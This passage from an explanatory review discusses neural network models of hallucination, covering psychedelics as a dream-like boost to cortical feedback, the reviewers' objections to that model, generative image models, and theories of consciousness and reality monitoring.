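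Animal studies also show that psychedelics increase plasticity. But the noise control increased plasticity too, so the result does not favour feedback as the cause. Bredenberg and colleagues compare the simulated changes to noise rather than useful learning. Such noise might help a network escape from a poor solution but could equally do harm.

Silencing the apical dendrites in the network's lowest layer made activity there vary less from picture to picture, and this reduction grew with α. Silencing the deepest layer had a similar effect. Neither change made any difference in the noise control. No one has yet tried the equivalent experiments in animals given a psychedelic.

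### Larger image models

To obtain richer images, the team applied the same idea to two much larger networks called very deep variational autoencoders. These also have upward and downward pathways, but they learn by backpropagation, which is biologically implausible. One had learned from small photographs of many kinds and the other from human faces. The team raised α only in the upper layers, to make the hallucinations more abstract.

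The first network produced textures and geometric shapes, and the second distorted faces in increasingly bizarre ways. In the photograph network, fine details changed at low values of α, and the overall layout changed only at higher values. This agrees with reports that low doses produce distortions and higher doses produce whole scenes. The photograph network also reproduced the main findings on variability and correlations. The silencing result was less consistent, because switching off the upper layers increased variability at one setting of α.

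Neither network shows how a person on a psychedelic comes to see a face in a curtain. The photograph network did not produce recognisable people or animals, and the face network had learned only faces. Unlike Suzuki and colleagues, the team also did not ask anyone who had taken a psychedelic to judge the images.

### Comparison with other accounts

Bredenberg and colleagues list five predictions and judge whether three other accounts agree with each: Ermentrout and Cowan's theory of geometric patterns, the REBUS theory of relaxed expectations, and DeepDream. "Replay" in the last row means the reactivation of patterns of brain activity during sleep or rest.

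| Prediction | Dream account | Ermentrout and Cowan | REBUS | DeepDream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons respond more variably to the same stimulus under the drug | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correlations between neurons, measured over many stimuli, stay the same | Yes | No | No | No |
| Silencing apical dendrites reduces variability more under the drug | Yes | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Silencing higher areas affects lower areas more under the drug | Yes | No | No | Yes |
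| The drug acts through the circuits that produce replay in sleep | Yes | No | No | No |

The first prediction cannot distinguish between the accounts. The fourth is the most useful for choosing between the dream account and REBUS, because they differ on whether the drug strengthens or weakens top-down influence. Even this test would be hard to interpret in a brain, where areas connect in so many directions that it is not always clear which are higher and which are lower.

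Some of the other entries are open to argument. The team did not simulate the rival accounts for this comparison, and a "No" in the last row may mean only that an account does not cover sleep. DeepDream, for example, does not involve replay. Bredenberg and colleagues also accept that other networks with learned feedback and offline generation, including Boltzmann machines, may be very difficult to distinguish from theirs by experiment. Evidence for the predictions would therefore support this family of models rather than the wake-sleep algorithm in particular.

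### The reviewers' objections

The journal *eLife* publishes its reviews alongside its articles, and its editors rated the evidence "convincing" but the importance of the findings only "useful", the lowest of five grades. Their main reservation was that the model may not apply to drugs that act on the serotonin 2A receptor in particular.

According to the published reviews, one of the two reviewers still held this view after the revision. The reviewer pointed out that ketamine and salvinorin A, the active compound in the plant *Salvia divinorum*, act on other receptors and cause different visual effects. Salvinorin A may even be more dreamlike than LSD. Bredenberg and colleagues replied that many mechanisms could raise α, including these drugs and some hallucination disorders. They had focused on the 2A receptor because its action is comparatively simple and well studied.

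This reply largely concedes the objection. Nothing in the simulations represents a serotonin receptor, and the link to psychedelics depends entirely on the separate argument about dendrites. The model is better understood as a description of what would happen if feedback gained influence for any reason.

The reviewer also asked about lisuride, a drug that stimulates the 2A receptor but rarely causes hallucinations at ordinary doses. The researchers offered two possible explanations. The first is that lisuride binds more strongly than LSD to another serotonin receptor, 1A, which reduces spontaneous activity in the cortex. The second is that the relevant 2A receptors may lie inside neurons. Drugs that cannot enter cells cause neither increased plasticity nor the head twitches used as a rough sign of hallucination in animals, but both effects occurred when experimenters made the cell membrane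 permeable.

Another objection is that psychedelics seemed to increase signals from lower areas to higher ones in some studies. One study found that the thalamus had more influence on the cortex. The researchers replied that it had not separated the parts of the thalamus that relay sensory signals from those that exchange signals with higher cortex, and that later studies found an increase from the latter. Another study found that waves of activity travelled from visual cortex to higher areas under DMT. The researchers suggested three explanations, including misleading statistics and activity that starts within visual cortex itself. Nobody has tested which is right, so the DMT result remains a problem for the model. Direct recordings support the researchers' account more clearly, because they show that sensory input has less effect on the cortex under these drugs.

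The reviewers also doubted that waking perception runs only from the senses upwards. Bredenberg and colleagues agree that the brain mixes both directions in waking and sleep, and say they separated them to make training practical. This simplification could affect estimates of how much feedback contributes to hallucination, because waking perception in their model normally uses no feedback. The same increase in feedback might have a smaller or different effect in a brain that uses it all the time. The larger image models partly address this concern because they use some feedback during ordinary perception.

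### Do psychedelic experiences resemble dreams?

The dream account would be more plausible if people described psychedelic experiences and dreams in similar ways. *The Experience Elicited by Hallucinogens Presents the Highest Similarity to Dreaming* (Sanz, Zamberlan and colleagues, 2018) compared online reports about 165 psychoactive substances with reports from a dream diary website. It separated lucid dreams, in which the dreamer was fully aware of dreaming, from dreams with the lowest level of awareness.

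The team removed drug names, slang and terms for ways of taking the drugs, and a program then counted how often each remaining word appeared in the reports for each substance. The program grouped words that tend to occur in similar contexts, so that "roses" and "daisies" could count as related, and correlated the results with those for dreams.

| Substance | Main action | Rank, lucid dreams | Rank, non-lucid dreams |
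|---|---|---|---|
| LSD | Stimulates serotonin 2A receptors | 1 | 2 |
| *Datura* plants | Block acetylcholine | 3 | 1 |
| Cannabis | Stimulates cannabinoid receptors | 5 | 5 |
| *Salvia divinorum* | Stimulates kappa opioid receptors | 8 | 19 |
| DMT | Stimulates serotonin 2A receptors | 15 | 29 |
| MDMA | Releases serotonin and other messengers | 16 | 9 |
| Ketamine | Blocks NMDA receptors | 17 | 25 |

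LSD's position fits the dream account, and hallucinogens ranked well above stimulants, sedatives and antidepressants. But Sanz and colleagues found no significant difference among psychedelics, dissociative drugs such as ketamine, and deliriants such as *Datura*. This supports the reviewer's broader point that a dreamlike experience does not indicate action at the 2A receptor, but not the suggestion that *Salvia* is more dreamlike than LSD, at least by this measure.

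*Datura* is especially hard to fit into any simple account of dreaming because it blocks acetylcholine, which is plentiful in REM sleep. *Datura* reports may resemble dreams because both involve lifelike people and events that the person mistakes for reality. Psychedelic users usually know they have taken a drug, and their imagery is often simpler. Words such as "pattern" and "color" were common in the LSD reports, but words for simple imagery were less prominent among the terms shared with dreams.

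The method also measures what people write about, not how the experience feels. The most common shared terms included "street", "outside", "mom" and "brother", which could appear in almost any story. Cannabis and MDMA ranked highly although neither is mainly a hallucinogen, which suggests the measure partly reflects storytelling. Substances with many reports may also rank higher because more text gives a steadier word count. The number of reports cannot fully explain the rankings, however, since peyote ranked second for lucid dreams with only 23 reports.

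Sanz and colleagues cite a laboratory study that gives more direct evidence. LSD made people's mental imagery more bizarre (containing impossible or incongruous events), and this effect depended on the 2A receptor. Dreams are reliably bizarre, so the finding links the receptor to at least one dreamlike quality.

### Sleep-like activity in awake animals

Animal recordings show that a psychedelic can give a waking brain some features of sleep. For *Vigilance state dissociation induced by 5-MeO-DMT in mice*, Bréant, Prius Mengual and colleagues (2026) injected mice with 5-MeO-DMT, a short-acting relative of DMT. For about 45 minutes, slow waves like those of deep, non-REM sleep appeared in the cortex while the mice explored, groomed and built nests. In primary visual cortex, whole groups of neurons briefly stopped firing during these waves, which is normally rare in waking animals. Faster rhythms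 stayed at waking levels, and the pupils widened by 75 per cent.

*5-MeO-DMT induces sleep-like LFP spectral signatures in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Souza, Souza and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a related result in awake rats. The researchers recorded from 17 animals and found activity that resembled deep sleep at some times and REM sleep at others, even though the rats were moving around, according to *Psychedelics integrate sleep-like spectral brain patterns into waking consciousness, study suggests* (Dolan, 2024).

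These findings make a mixed state of waking and sleep more believable, but they match the wake-sleep model only loosely. Bredenberg and colleagues consider REM sleep the better candidate, because REM dreams are more bizarre and less closely tied to recent events. But the clearest effect in the mice was a feature of non-REM sleep, and in both species the drug weakened theta waves, a rhythm that is strong in REM sleep. The slow waves and silent periods also do not show that the cortex was generating anything like a percept.

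The effects on later sleep leave it unclear whether the drug state serves the same function as REM sleep. If it did, the mice might have needed less REM sleep afterward. They at first had less than usual, but then more than made up for it over the next 48 hours. Older human studies cited by Sanz and colleagues found that LSD taken before or during sleep increased REM sleep, so the effect may depend on the drug, the dose or the species.

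5-MeO-DMT is also a poor test of the serotonin 2A account, because it binds about 100 times more strongly to the 1A receptor. When Bréant and colleagues blocked the 1A receptor, the slow waves became stronger, so that receptor does not seem to cause them. The 2A receptor or other serotonin receptors could still be responsible. The drug also weakens one explanation for lisuride, which is that strong binding to 1A prevents hallucinations. 5-MeO-DMT binds strongly to 1A and still has profound effects on people, although not all of them need be visual.

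The team also infused the drug into a small part of the cortex that processes touch. This barely changed the animals' behaviour or brain waves, which suggests that the sleep-like state may require other regions or a much larger area of cortex. A direct test of the dream account would be to record from the apical and basal dendrites of the same neurons during waking, during REM sleep and under a more selective 2A drug. If the account is right, the drug should shift the balance between the two inputs in the same direction as REM sleep does, and silencing the apical dendrites should bring the neurons' responses closer to normal.

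## What a network needs in order to generate without a stimulus

The deep Boltzmann machine and the wake-sleep network can both produce a digit without being shown one, but many networks that process images cannot. In 2013, Reichert and colleagues argued that this inability rules out several well-known models of vision as explanations of hallucination, even if those models can explain illusions. Engineers have since built image generators that start from random numbers, and many of these have nothing like the feedback in visual cortex. Their success shows that a network can generate rich content without feedback, which weakens part of the 2013 argument.

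### Why some networks might model only illusions

Someone who hallucinates a dog sees its shape, texture and colours, rather than merely thinking "dog". Reichert and colleagues infer that the brain state behind the hallucination must contain at least that much information, unless patients are making up the details. A classifier with a single output unit for "dog" does not meet this requirement, because the unit conveys only one bit when it switches on and cannot distinguish a dalmatian in one pose from a poodle in another.

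A Bayesian model of a single variable, such as speed, fails for a similar reason. Without input, it returns only the expected speed and no object.

Sparse coding comes closer because it represents whole images. It describes an image as a weighted sum of learned features:

image = Σ a_i φ_i + noise

Here φ_i is a feature, usually a short edge if the network has learned from photographs, and a_i is the amount of that feature in the image. Given a picture, the network finds a few features that together reproduce it. Choosing the amounts at random and adding up the features generates a picture, but it is a jumble of edges because the model treats each edge as an independent cause.

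Suppose a square in a certain position appears in one image out of 20 and consists of eight edges that appear only as parts of that square. A model that has learned what edges look like but not which ones belong together chooses each edge independently, with a probability of 1 in 20. It produces all eight together once in 20⁸ images, or about once in 26 billion.

Reichert and colleagues make the same criticism of the predictive coding model that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999. That model uses top-down predictions to interpret an image, but cannot generate structured images without an input image. A related model could recall images it had memorised.

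The last example Reichert and colleagues give is the autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. An autoencoder can repair a damaged picture, so it might help to explain some illusions. But a standard autoencoder has no way to choose a code when there is no image. If images of the digit 3 have codes near 2 and images of the digit 8 have codes near 40, a random code of 20 may decode to an unrecognisable image. Reichert and colleagues noted a possible exception, because other researchers had just published a way to sample from one type of autoencoder.

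### From noise to a picture

Variational autoencoders solve the problem of choosing a code. The encoder gives each number in the code a mean μ and a spread σ, and training adds a penalty if these differ from a standard bell curve:

penalty = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A mean of 3 with a spread of 0.1 has a penalty of 6.3, while a mean of 0.5 with a spread of 0.8 has a penalty of 0.17. Training therefore gathers the codes around zero and leaves few gaps between them. To make a new picture, a program draws random numbers from the bell curve and passes them through the decoder.

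Adversarial generators also start from random numbers but need no encoder. They learn to produce outputs that a discriminator network misclassifies as real data, as the generator in Suzuki and colleagues' hallucination model did. After training, they run without the discriminator.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise that a program has added to photographs. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise, removes a little of what the network identifies as noise, and gives the result back to the network. Some models repeat this up to 250 times.

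One might regard this repetition as a kind of feedback, since each output becomes the next input. One-pass generators do without it because they receive noise once and return a finished picture. The networks in *Second Order Drifting Models* (2026) produce handwritten digits in this way. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) describes a one-pass network that produces colour pictures of 256 × 256 pixels. A separate network analyses the generated pictures during training, but it is not used to generate pictures afterwards.

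Researchers often score such pictures by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a classifier's responses to generated and real images. Lower scores are better. The drifting network scored 1.61, while StyleGAN-XL, an adversarial generator that needs about 18 times as much computation, scored 2.30. The network in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) generates a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands. It scored 1.29, better than most of the diffusion models that use up to 250 steps.

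Repeated passes can still help. In *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026), a generator called MeanFlow scored 113.34 after one step and 25.12 after 25 steps (lower is better) with a setting that makes pictures follow their category label very closely. At a neutral setting, a variant scored 10.00 and 7.74. The benefit of repetition therefore depends heavily on the conditions, and good pictures do not always require it.

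These photograph generators also receive a category label, so they are closer to deliberate imagery than to spontaneous hallucination. But the label does not specify the pose, background or lighting, which vary with the random numbers.

### What the generators change

Variational autoencoders show that the autoencoder's difficulty was not fundamental. The adversarial and one-pass generators are weaker counterexamples to the 2013 argument, because Reichert and colleagues had excluded purely generative algorithms from computer graphics that cannot interpret images. A generator that cannot perceive isn't a model of a visual system that sometimes hallucinates, but it does show that rich visual content can arise without feedback.

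Top-down feedback in the visual hierarchy changes activity in stages that also process signals from the eyes. A one-pass generator has no such stages. One could still compare it to the downward half of the hierarchy, as Schartner and Timmermann did with StyleGAN, because its signals run from an abstract code to pixels.

Illusions are also unlikely to be the easier test for every network. *The Art of Deception* (2024) tested generative models on colour and brightness illusions. A diffusion model reproduced many of the human effects when the researchers ran it in reverse for five steps, from the picture towards noise. A standard variational autoencoder scored close to zero on most of the illusion sets, although such networks can generate pictures. This is the opposite of what the 2013 argument suggests for autoencoders, though the result may not extend to other kinds of illusion.

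### Predictive coding networks that generate

Predictive coding has also advanced since the early models. Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz (2025), in *Bidirectional predictive coding*, describe a network in which every hidden layer receives predictions from both above and below. Its units change their activity to reduce the total prediction error:

E = Σ (α_g / 2) |x_l − W f(x_(l+1))|² + Σ (α_d / 2) |x_l − V f(x_(l−1))|²

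Here *x_l* is the activity of layer *l*, and *f* converts activity into a signal. The first sum measures errors in the downward predictions, which use the connections W, and the second measures errors in the upward predictions, which use the connections V. The constants α_g and α_d set how much each kind of error counts.

A network was trained on labelled images of handwritten digits. When its top layer was then clamped to a label and its pixels were allowed to change for 100 steps, it produced clear pictures of the chosen digits. A version with only upward predictions produced pictures with hardly any recognisable features.

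That version fails, even though it has downward signals that carry prediction errors, because many pictures fit the same label. In a toy network whose output is the sum of two pixels, for example, an output of 1 could come from pixel values of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 6 and −5. The real network has 784 pixels and only ten label units, so the label leaves far more possibilities open. Downward connections that have learned to predict pixels narrow these possibilities to pictures that look like digits.

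In this test, the researchers wanted the network to produce the average image of each digit. To get more varied examples, they started with random pixels and ran the network until its total error fell to the level of the best-fitting tenth of real test images. These digits had an FID of 44.4 (lower is better), compared with 140.5 for two combined networks that had learned the upward and downward predictions separately. Sharing hidden layers between the two directions therefore seems to matter, as well as having both directions.

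Feedback also helped the network recognise incomplete pictures. The network remained accurate with up to 80 per cent of the pixels missing, while networks without downward predictions became much less accurate once more than half were missing. But the experimenters always chose which digit to generate, so the study is a better model of imagery than of hallucination.

### Feedback that learns to reconstruct

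In *Brain-like Flexible Visual Inference by Harnessing Feedback-Feedforward Alignment*, Toosi and Issa (2023) trained a network that can produce digits without anyone choosing which ones. Its forward path turns a picture into ten numbers, one for each digit. They trained its feedback path to rebuild the picture from those numbers.

Each path also carries the errors that train the other. In ordinary backpropagation, errors travel through an exact mirror image of the forward connections, and it is unclear how neurons could maintain one. Here they travel through real connections in the opposite path. For a simple network with one hidden layer, the rules are:

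change in F₁ = η × B₂ e_f xᵀ

change in B₂ = η × F₁ e_b yᵀ

F₁ is the set of forward connections from the picture *x* to the hidden layer, and B₂ is the set of feedback connections from the output *y* to the hidden layer. e_f is the classification error, e_b is the reconstruction error, and η is the learning rate. The superscript T means that the rule multiplies each error signal by each input. The two paths align more closely over training.

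The network learned only to classify and reconstruct clean digits. To make it generate, Toosi and Issa gave it random noise and ran the two paths in a loop. Each cycle moved the picture part of the way towards its reconstruction and added new noise:

new picture = picture + h × (reconstruction − picture) + noise

The step size *h* grew over the cycles. Digits emerged from the noise after 45 cycles in some examples and after about 100 in others. For "imagery", the researchers also added the average activity pattern for a chosen digit to the top layer on every cycle.

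Adding more noise produced better digits in both cases, though hallucinations then typically took twice as many cycles. Toosi and Issa suggest that spontaneous activity in the brain may refine hallucinations in a similar way. This is speculative, because they judged the pictures mostly by eye. Extra noise also brought no clear benefit when the network had to complete digits partly hidden by a black square.

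Control experiments with noisy digits suggest that the feedback must learn to reconstruct. Ordinary classifiers did not remain stable when the team used the pathways that had carried errors during training as feedback. Autoencoders remained stable, so the particular alignment rule may not be essential. The looping method comes from earlier work on autoencoders trained to remove noise, which offer another way to avoid the 2013 objection.

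The network has not generated anything as complex as a face. It performed worse than backpropagation on small colour photographs, so Toosi and Issa tested generation only on digits. The loop has to change the input picture, as DeepDream does, although here the downward path is a trained part of the network.

### Using a classifier's training signals during perception

*Generative inference unifies feedback processing for learning and perception*, a successor to this work, does not use training for reconstruction. It argues that a network trained only to recognise objects also learns a good deal about what images look like. During training, feedback pathways carry error signals that change the network's connections. Toosi and Miller explain that the same pathways can instead change the network's activity during perception, moving it towards a more probable interpretation.

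This is surprising because a classifier does not directly learn how probable each image is. By Bayes' rule,

∇ log P(image | label) = ∇ log P(label | image) + ∇ log P(image)

where ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the image raises the quantity most steeply. A classifier learns P(label | image), which supplies only the first term on the right. Without the second term, a program can raise the classifier's confidence by making changes that look meaningless to people. Toosi and Miller argue that, under certain assumptions, the gradients of classification error still contain useful information about which images are likely.

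With this method, recognition networks completed shapes, produced illusory contours and formed patterns that the team compares to imagination. Training affects the result. According to *Unifying Gestalt Principles Through Inference-Time Prior Integration*, networks trained on objects produced the Kanizsa illusion, but networks trained only on faces or scenes did not. In this illusion, people see the edges of a shape although only its corners are marked.

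Feedback also caused delayed responses in the early layers, similar to those in visual cortex, and disrupting the feedback removed them. *A unified computational framework for visual dysfunctions in psychosis* presents a related model in which a single parameter controls how strongly the network uses what it has learned. Changing this parameter moves the network from normal perception to psychosis-like states.

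Like DeepDream, the method uses a classifier's gradients, but Toosi and Miller treat those gradients as part of perception, while DeepDream uses them as an outside tool for editing a picture. Their interpretation is plausible only if feedback in the brain can carry similar signals. Patterns that resemble imagination are also weaker evidence of generation than the complete digits the Boltzmann machine produces.

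### Generation and feedback are separate

*How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* contrasts largely feedforward vision with inference from a generative model, which researchers often think involves top-down predictions. Several of the networks above either generate or use feedback, but not both, even though this contrast makes it natural to assume that generating requires feedback.

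| Network | Does it generate without a stimulus? | Does it use feedback while perceiving? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Boltzmann machine | Yes | Yes |
| One-pass image generator | Yes, from random numbers | No, it does not perceive |
| Wake-sleep network | Yes, in its sleep phase | No, not in its normal wake phase |
| Early predictive coding network | No, it produces only unstructured features | Yes |
| Plain classifier | No | No |
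| DeepDream | Only by altering a picture, which may begin as noise | No, an outside program calculates the changes |

Feedback is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generation. A one-pass generator produces detailed pictures without feedback, while an early predictive coding network uses feedback to perceive but cannot produce an object by itself. To generate, a network must learn which features belong together and have some way of drawing examples from what it has learned. A model of hallucination must also perceive, so that researchers can compare its state when an object is present with its state when nothing is there. Feedback is one way to connect generation and perception. For example, Tolooshams, Shi and colleagues (2025) use it in *A Feedback Mechanism in Generative Networks to Remove Visual Degradation* to help a generative network recover a clear image from degraded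 input.

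## What theories of consciousness say about content generated without input

A network can have generation or feedback without the other, and theories of consciousness disagree about which of them matters. Recurrent processing theory ties experience to feedback, while information generation theory ties it to generating content. Other theories require something that none of the hallucination models has, such as a mechanism that checks whether content is real or one that shares it with the rest of the system.

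### Feedback that no stimulus started

In the version of recurrent processing theory in *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”*, feedback is enough to make any system conscious, even one that cannot report its experiences. A DBM would then count as conscious both when it perceives a triangle and when it hallucinates one.

Lamme's main evidence, however, comes from experiments that used a stimulus. In backward masking, a second picture follows the first after about 40 milliseconds, and people do not see the first. The first picture still causes a feedforward sweep, but the sweep from the second suppresses the feedback that would have followed. In another experiment, each eye is shown a face in red and green, but the colours of face and background are swapped between the two eyes. Both pictures cause a feedforward sweep, but at any moment the viewer sees only the one also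 receiving feedback.

These results suggest that a feedforward sweep isn't enough for conscious vision, but they don't show that feedback is enough when no sweep came first. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* finds strong evidence that recurrent processing may be necessary, but says it is unclear, and perhaps untestable, whether it is sufficient. The theory allows for experiences that people cannot report, so the only sign of such an experience would be the recurrent processing.

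Hallucinations partly avoid this problem, because people can report them and no stimulus started them. If blocking only the feedback to early visual areas ended a hallucination, that would be good evidence that feedback matters without a stimulus. The case of the patient whose hallucinations stopped during magnetic stimulation comes close to this test, but the stimulation affected all activity in those areas, including signals travelling to higher areas.

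Some researchers doubt that feedback has this role. *Open and closed loops* describes a model of attention that relies heavily on feedback to strengthen relevant signals, but its developers do not think this feedback explains consciousness. *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* denies that visual consciousness needs feedback from higher areas to V1. On this view, feedforward signals arriving in the middle layer of V1 reflect what a person sees, while feedback reflects what the person thinks. If that is right, the DBM's top-down connections have little to do with experience. The activity that builds up in early visual cortex before a Charles Bonnet hallucination fits this view fairly well but does not rule out a role for feedback.

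### Early visual cortex in imagery and hallucination

Mental imagery, like hallucination, occurs without a matching stimulus. *Neural dynamics of perceptual inference and its reversal during imagery* reports that activity during imagery moves from high-level visual areas down to low-level ones, reversing the order of early perception. Later in perception, activity passes up and down the visual hierarchy about 11 times a second. During the hallucinations that Hahamy and colleagues recorded, activity rose first in early areas and then in higher ones, unlike in imagery or later perception.

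Imagery and perception also differ in strength. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) describe two likely reasons in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*. Without input from the eyes, imagery doesn't activate the excitatory neurons in the middle layer of V1. It also seems to start in higher areas, where neurons have large receptive fields, so the signal that reaches early areas is less precise. *Defining imagination* likewise concludes that perception and imagery share visual cortex but differ in the direction and strength of the signal.

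If any feedback is sufficient for experience, recurrent processing theory correctly implies that imagery and hallucinations are both conscious. But feedback alone then can't explain why a hallucinated face looks present in the room and an imagined one does not. If experience requires a complete loop, a single downward wave of activity is not enough for conscious imagery, so the theory has to assume that some activity travels back up.

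The networks differ in the same way. The single downward pass in the wake-sleep network's sleep phase resembles imagery, while the DBM's repeated updates are closer to the later part of perception.

### Does repeated sampling count?

A DBM is recurrent because its hidden layers repeatedly affect one another. The same sampling cycles run during the silent period before the network begins to hallucinate. If recurrence alone made a system conscious, the network would already be conscious during that period, when its hidden layers represent nothing.

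A defender of the theory could reply that the loops must carry organised content, and Lamme's later work supports a requirement of this kind. *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (Lamme, 2020) distinguishes four stages of vision: fully invisible, subjectively invisible, unattended and clearly visible. Lamme proposes that the brain can extract features and categorise objects even when a stimulus is invisible, but that it groups parts together and separates a figure from its background only in the last two stages. He considers this perceptual organisation central to the change from unconscious to conscious seeing.

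By this standard, the classifier in DeepDream mostly performs functions that can be unconscious. The DBM does somewhat more, because it joins edges into a whole triangle and fills in missing parts of a damaged one. But its training images show a single shape on an empty background, so it barely has to separate figure from ground. The DBM would be a more convincing case if it could hallucinate one object in front of another.

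The wake-sleep network contains loops only at the intermediate values of α that represent a psychedelic, so the theory, taken literally, implies that the network is conscious only when "drugged". This is weak evidence about either drugs or the theory, because the model's strict separation of waking and sleep is a simplification.

Reichert and colleagues suggest that feedback might matter for experience because it supplies detail. To recognise a dog in any pose, higher areas may discard details such as its exact outline, and feedback could restore them. Alternatively, higher areas may keep the details in a form that the rest of the brain cannot easily use, and feedback could make them explicit. In either case, a system that got the same detail in another way might not need feedback. The team also states that rich content is necessary but not sufficient for a hallucinatory experience.

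### Why a brain might need a reality check

Higher-order theories hold that a sensory state is conscious only if the system also represents that state. Hakwan Lau developed a version, and Fleming a related one, in which circuits in prefrontal cortex classify sensory activity as either reflecting the world or being noise. This classification determines whether the activity becomes conscious.

Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, explain why a brain would need to tell imagination from reality. Someone who wants to know whether a couch will fit through a door can imagine turning it. A separate imagination system could do this without risk of confusion, but it would have to duplicate everything the perceptual system has learned about how objects move. Copying only the current image would not help, just as a photograph of a video game doesn't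 show what happens next. Reusing the perceptual system is more efficient, and there is now good evidence that the brain does so. But the same activity can then mean either that a couch is there or that someone is imagining one.

Two clues could help the brain tell imagery from perception, but neither is reliable. Imagery usually contains less sensory detail, although some imagery tasks require a lot of it. People usually control their imagery, but images also come to mind involuntarily, and people use top-down control in ordinary perception when they pay attention. Dijkstra and colleagues therefore expect the brain to weigh several clues and reach a graded judgement.

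The DBM has the same problem. The same units represent both real and hallucinated triangles, and no part of the network records whether a triangle is real or hallucinated.

### Experiments on imagined and real gratings

Dijkstra and Fleming tested three ways in which imagery and perception might interact. Suppose that imagining a striped pattern (a grating) produces a signal of 2, a faint real grating produces a signal of 1, and people judge anything above 2.5 to be real. If the brain keeps the signals separate, it compares only the 1 with the threshold and misses the real grating. If it treats matching input as a product of imagination, it subtracts the imagery signal, gets −1 and again misses the grating. If it adds the signals, the total is 3 and the grating seems real. When the real and imagined gratings tilt in different directions, the brain does not add their signals, and neither reaches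 the threshold. On the adding account, a person whose imagery signal reaches 2.8 will judge the imagined grating to be real even when no grating is present.

In the first experiment, participants imagined a tilted grating ten times while they watched moving visual noise. Each time, they rated the vividness of their imagery from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, a faint real grating gradually appeared without warning, tilted either the same way as the imagined one or at right angles to it. The researchers then asked whether a real grating had been on the screen. They asked each person only once, because people who know that real gratings may appear start looking for them.

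Of the 272 people in the final sample, 41 per cent judged the grating to be real when it matched their imagery, compared with 25 per cent when it didn't. In the matching group, those who judged it real reported more vivid imagery on that trial than those who didn't (3.12 against 2.16). In a second experiment, 339 people were never shown a grating. About 12 per cent still said one had been there, and they too reported more vivid imagery than the rest (2.80 against 2.29). Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that the brain adds the signals from imagery and perception and compares the total with a reality threshold.

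The difference between 41 and 25 per cent probably exaggerates the effect of combining imagined and real signals. The researchers excluded 36 people who reported a grating with the wrong tilt. When the tilts differed, this removed people who mistook their imagined grating for a real one, but when the tilts matched, the same mistake counted as a correct answer. If 25 per cent of people detected the real grating and 12 per cent of the others mistook their imagery for one, 34 per cent would say "real" even if the signals never combined.

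The model is also only qualitative. Its threshold equals the average strength of imagery, which implies that about half of the people in the second experiment would report seeing a grating that was not there. Far fewer did. The ratings still support the more basic claim that vivid imagery is easier to mistake for perception.

In a later experiment, reported in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, 102 participants were told to look for real gratings while imagining the same grating, one at right angles to it, or nothing. They were more willing to report a grating when they imagined the same one than when they imagined nothing (a response criterion of 0.01 against 0.22, where lower means more willing). The difference between the two imagery conditions narrowly missed significance (P = 0.0502), so imagery in general may account for part of the effect.

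### Where the brain might make the judgement

Dijkstra and Fleming also reanalysed brain scans of 35 people who had rated how vividly they imagined some pictures and how clearly they saw others. Both ratings correlated with activity in the same three areas, two in the frontal lobes and one in the anterior insula, a region folded beneath them. A program trained to distinguish high from low ratings in one task from brain activity could also do so in the other, but it was right only 52 to 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

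Overall activity in early visual cortex did not vary with the vividness ratings, but patterns of activity there carried some information about the picture. A program trained on activity during vivid imagery identified what people were seeing slightly better than chance (51.3 per cent), while one trained on activity during faint imagery did not (49.8 per cent). These results suggest that vivid imagery resembles perception more closely than faint imagery does, though the effects are very small.

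In 2025, Dijkstra's team scanned people while they imagined patterns and looked for real ones. According to Scientific American, people were again more likely to report a pattern that matched their imagery, even when it wasn't there. The fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain active in both seeing and imagining, was more active when they reported a pattern, whether real or imagined. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, interpret the study as evidence that higher brain regions monitor signals in the fusiform gyrus to determine whether something is present.

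This interpretation fits Lau's theory, but there is a simpler one. If the fusiform gyrus responds more strongly to stronger images, and people report stronger images as real, its activity will correlate with their answers even if no dedicated circuit monitors it. To test which interpretation is right, researchers could disrupt the higher regions while leaving the fusiform signal unchanged. If Lau's theory is right, this should change what people experience as real, not just what they report.

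Strength is also unlikely to be the only clue. *Imagery* traces the idea to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that people experience vivid appearances as real and faint ones as imaginary. People can vividly imagine impossible objects without believing in them, so plausibility and control must count too. In 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky secretly projected pictures of the objects people were imagining, and they mistook the pictures for their own imagery. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that participants required a stronger signal before accepting an image as real because projected images were so uncommon then. Perky's sample was also small, and the result may have been a false positive.

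### Patients who know that nothing is there

Charles Bonnet syndrome seems to contradict the idea that an experience feels real because the brain has judged it to be real. People with the syndrome see a figure as sharp as anything they have ever seen, yet know that it isn't there. This should not happen if a single mechanism both created the experience and determined the belief.

The easiest reply is that one judgement is automatic and makes a figure look present, while a second is a considered belief that can draw on memory, touch or a doctor's explanation. Dijkstra and Fleming similarly distinguish experiencing something as real from knowing that it is. The distinction also applies to lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming while the dream continues.

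The Charles Bonnet model is compatible with this reply. Homeostatic adaptation returns activity in the hidden layers to its normal level, so a mechanism that relied only on signal strength would classify the hallucination as real. Reichert and colleagues add that the adaptation is confined to the parts of the visual system that have lost input. There is therefore no reason to expect damage to prefrontal areas, and patients should be able to work out that the figure is unreal, at least on reflection or after someone corrects them. However, the network contains no prefrontal area, so this is an inference from what it leaves out. In psychosis, where people may have both hallucinations and delusions, the considered judgement would then fail as well.

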